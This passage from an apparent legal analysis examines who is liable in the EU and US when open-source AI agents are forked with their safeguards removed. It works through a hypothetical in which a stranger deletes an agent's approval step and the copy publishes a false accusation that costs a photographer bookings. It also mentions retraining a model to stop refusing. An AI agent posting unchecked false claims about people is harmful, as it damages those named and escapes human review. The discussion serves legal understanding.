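- They change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

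A company that turns OpenClaw into a tool for ranking job applicants would therefore take on the provider's duties, including human oversight. Someone who removes the approval step from a personal assistant would not, because the assistant isn't high-risk before or after the change. The rule on substantial modification therefore doesn't cover the most ordinary kind of stripped fork.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the high-risk duties on uses such as hiring start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, so a company with such a use should check the current consolidated text for the start date.

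Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people in such a way that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It isn't clear whether this binds a volunteer who publishes an agent, because the Act defines placing a system "on the market" as a commercial activity, but its definition of putting a system "into service" doesn't mention commerce.

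Retraining the model rarely changes who answers for it in law. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes far less.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Under those rules, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

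From December 2027, manufacturers must also sell products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities during a stated support period. A company that sells an agent with its sandbox switched off may find that default hard to justify. Under Article 22, someone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available commercially counts as its manufacturer, at least for the part they changed.

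Volunteers who publish free code outside any commercial activity are not manufacturers. The Act has a category with lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation may well be one, but an individual can't be, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations. From December 2027 a steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine a steward.

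Article 13 could help upstream projects. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component will have to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. The MIT licence doesn't require this. A company selling a closed fork of OpenClaw would have to share its security fixes with the maintainers, but not its other improvements.

#### The Product Liability Directive

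The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which expressly includes software, lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt under Article 2(2). If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it isn't. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. Removing an approval step could be a substantial modification, since it may increase the risk in a way the original developer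 hadn't planned for.

The directive lets a person claim only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and the loss of data they didn't use professionally. Lost income or a damaged reputation isn't enough on its own. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so other claims depend mostly on each country's own law, which usually requires the victim to show that someone was at fault.

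Under the Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065), a company that hosts other people's material isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. It must give people a way to report such content, but the law can't oblige it to monitor everything.

### United States law

The best-known American AI safety laws cover the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at large frontier developers.

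A person who edits SOUL.md or deletes a permission check doesn't train a model, so neither law covers them. A fork that wrecks one person's reputation also falls far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a victim can't use it to claim compensation.

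This leaves ordinary liability, which varies by state. Under negligence law, a victim has to show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. An operator who gives an agent access to the public internet, removes the approval step and ignores what happens next is an obvious defendant. The victim can't sue the agent itself, because it isn't a legal person.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The section is more relevant to forks than anything in SB 53 because it expressly covers people who modify an AI.

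Product liability is less certain. The usual rule covers businesses that sell or distribute products, which leaves out most volunteers. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the design of its app, but the parties settled before the court issued a final ruling.

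Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from claims over what their users post. It should also protect a blogging site that hosts an agent's post. It isn't clear whether it would protect the provider whose model wrote the post, because the law doesn't protect a company that helped to create the content.

### One case under both systems

Suppose Dana, a volunteer, publishes her agent Heron free under the MIT licence. Its harness requires approval before every public post. An anonymous stranger copies Heron, deletes the approval step, and tells the copy to run a blog of consumer warnings as a hobby. The copy then posts a false claim that Noor, a wedding photographer, takes deposits and never turns up. Noor loses $8,000 in bookings.

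| Who | What they could do | Are they likely to be liable to Noor? |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger | Stop the agent and remove the post | Yes, if Noor can identify them and prove fault |
| Dana | Warn users, but not recall the copy | Probably not |
| The model's provider | Close the account, if the model is hosted | Uncertain, but unlikely on these facts |
| The blog's host | Remove the post | Not in the US; possibly in the EU if it ignores a valid complaint |
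| GitHub or a registry | Little, if the fork is private | No |

The blog's host can help Noor fastest, because it can take the post down without knowing what wrote it. The provider could close the stranger's account, but Noor may not know which provider to ask. The provider also couldn't have told from the text alone that the accusation was false.

#### The stranger

The stranger has the weakest defence. In the US, a private person suing for defamation generally has to show at least negligence, and the stranger's deletion of the approval step is good evidence of that. The stranger might argue that they never read the post and so never published it. Courts haven't settled how much an operator must know about an agent's statement to be responsible for it. In California, at least, the stranger couldn't simply blame the agent.

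In the EU, Noor would rely mainly on national defamation or negligence law. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help, because the stranger runs the blog as a hobby and Noor's loss is financial. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification wouldn't apply either, since Heron isn't a high-risk system.

#### Dana and the provider

Dana published a version with a working safeguard, which a stranger then removed. An American court would probably see the stranger's decision as the main cause of the harm. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive exempts Dana's free software, although Noor could still try to show under national law that Dana was at fault.

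Dana shouldn't rely on the MIT licence for protection against Noor, who never accepted its disclaimer of all liability. The case against Dana would be stronger if she had shipped Heron with approval switched off, or had advertised it as a way to post about people without checking. No court appears to have decided how far an agent's publisher must anticipate what forkers will remove.

If Noor sued the provider, she would need to prove that it was at fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court in 2025 rejected a defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because the plaintiff hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault and the reader hadn't believed the statement. The reasoning about belief wouldn't apply to Noor's claim, because her customers did believe the post.

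#### If the facts were different

Suppose a company had removed the approval step and sold the fork in the EU for €20 a month, and the agent had wiped Noor's family photographs. If the company released this version after 9 December 2026, it would probably count as a manufacturer under the new directive. Noor wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. If she had a plausible case, she could ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court could presume a defect if the technology made it excessively difficult to prove one. She would still have to answer any argument that a backup or another program had caused the loss.

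#### Finding the stranger

In the original case, Noor's main obstacle is not knowing whom to sue. In the US, she could file a claim against an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the blog's host or the model's provider to hand over account details. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, because anonymous speech has constitutional protection. She would have to act quickly, since California allows only one year to file a defamation claim.

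A payment record at the provider could lead her to the stranger. If the stranger used a stolen API key, the record would lead to the key's owner, who is another victim. If they ran an open-weight model at home and reached the blog through a service that hid their address, there might be no useful record, and Noor could have a strong claim but nobody to bring it against.
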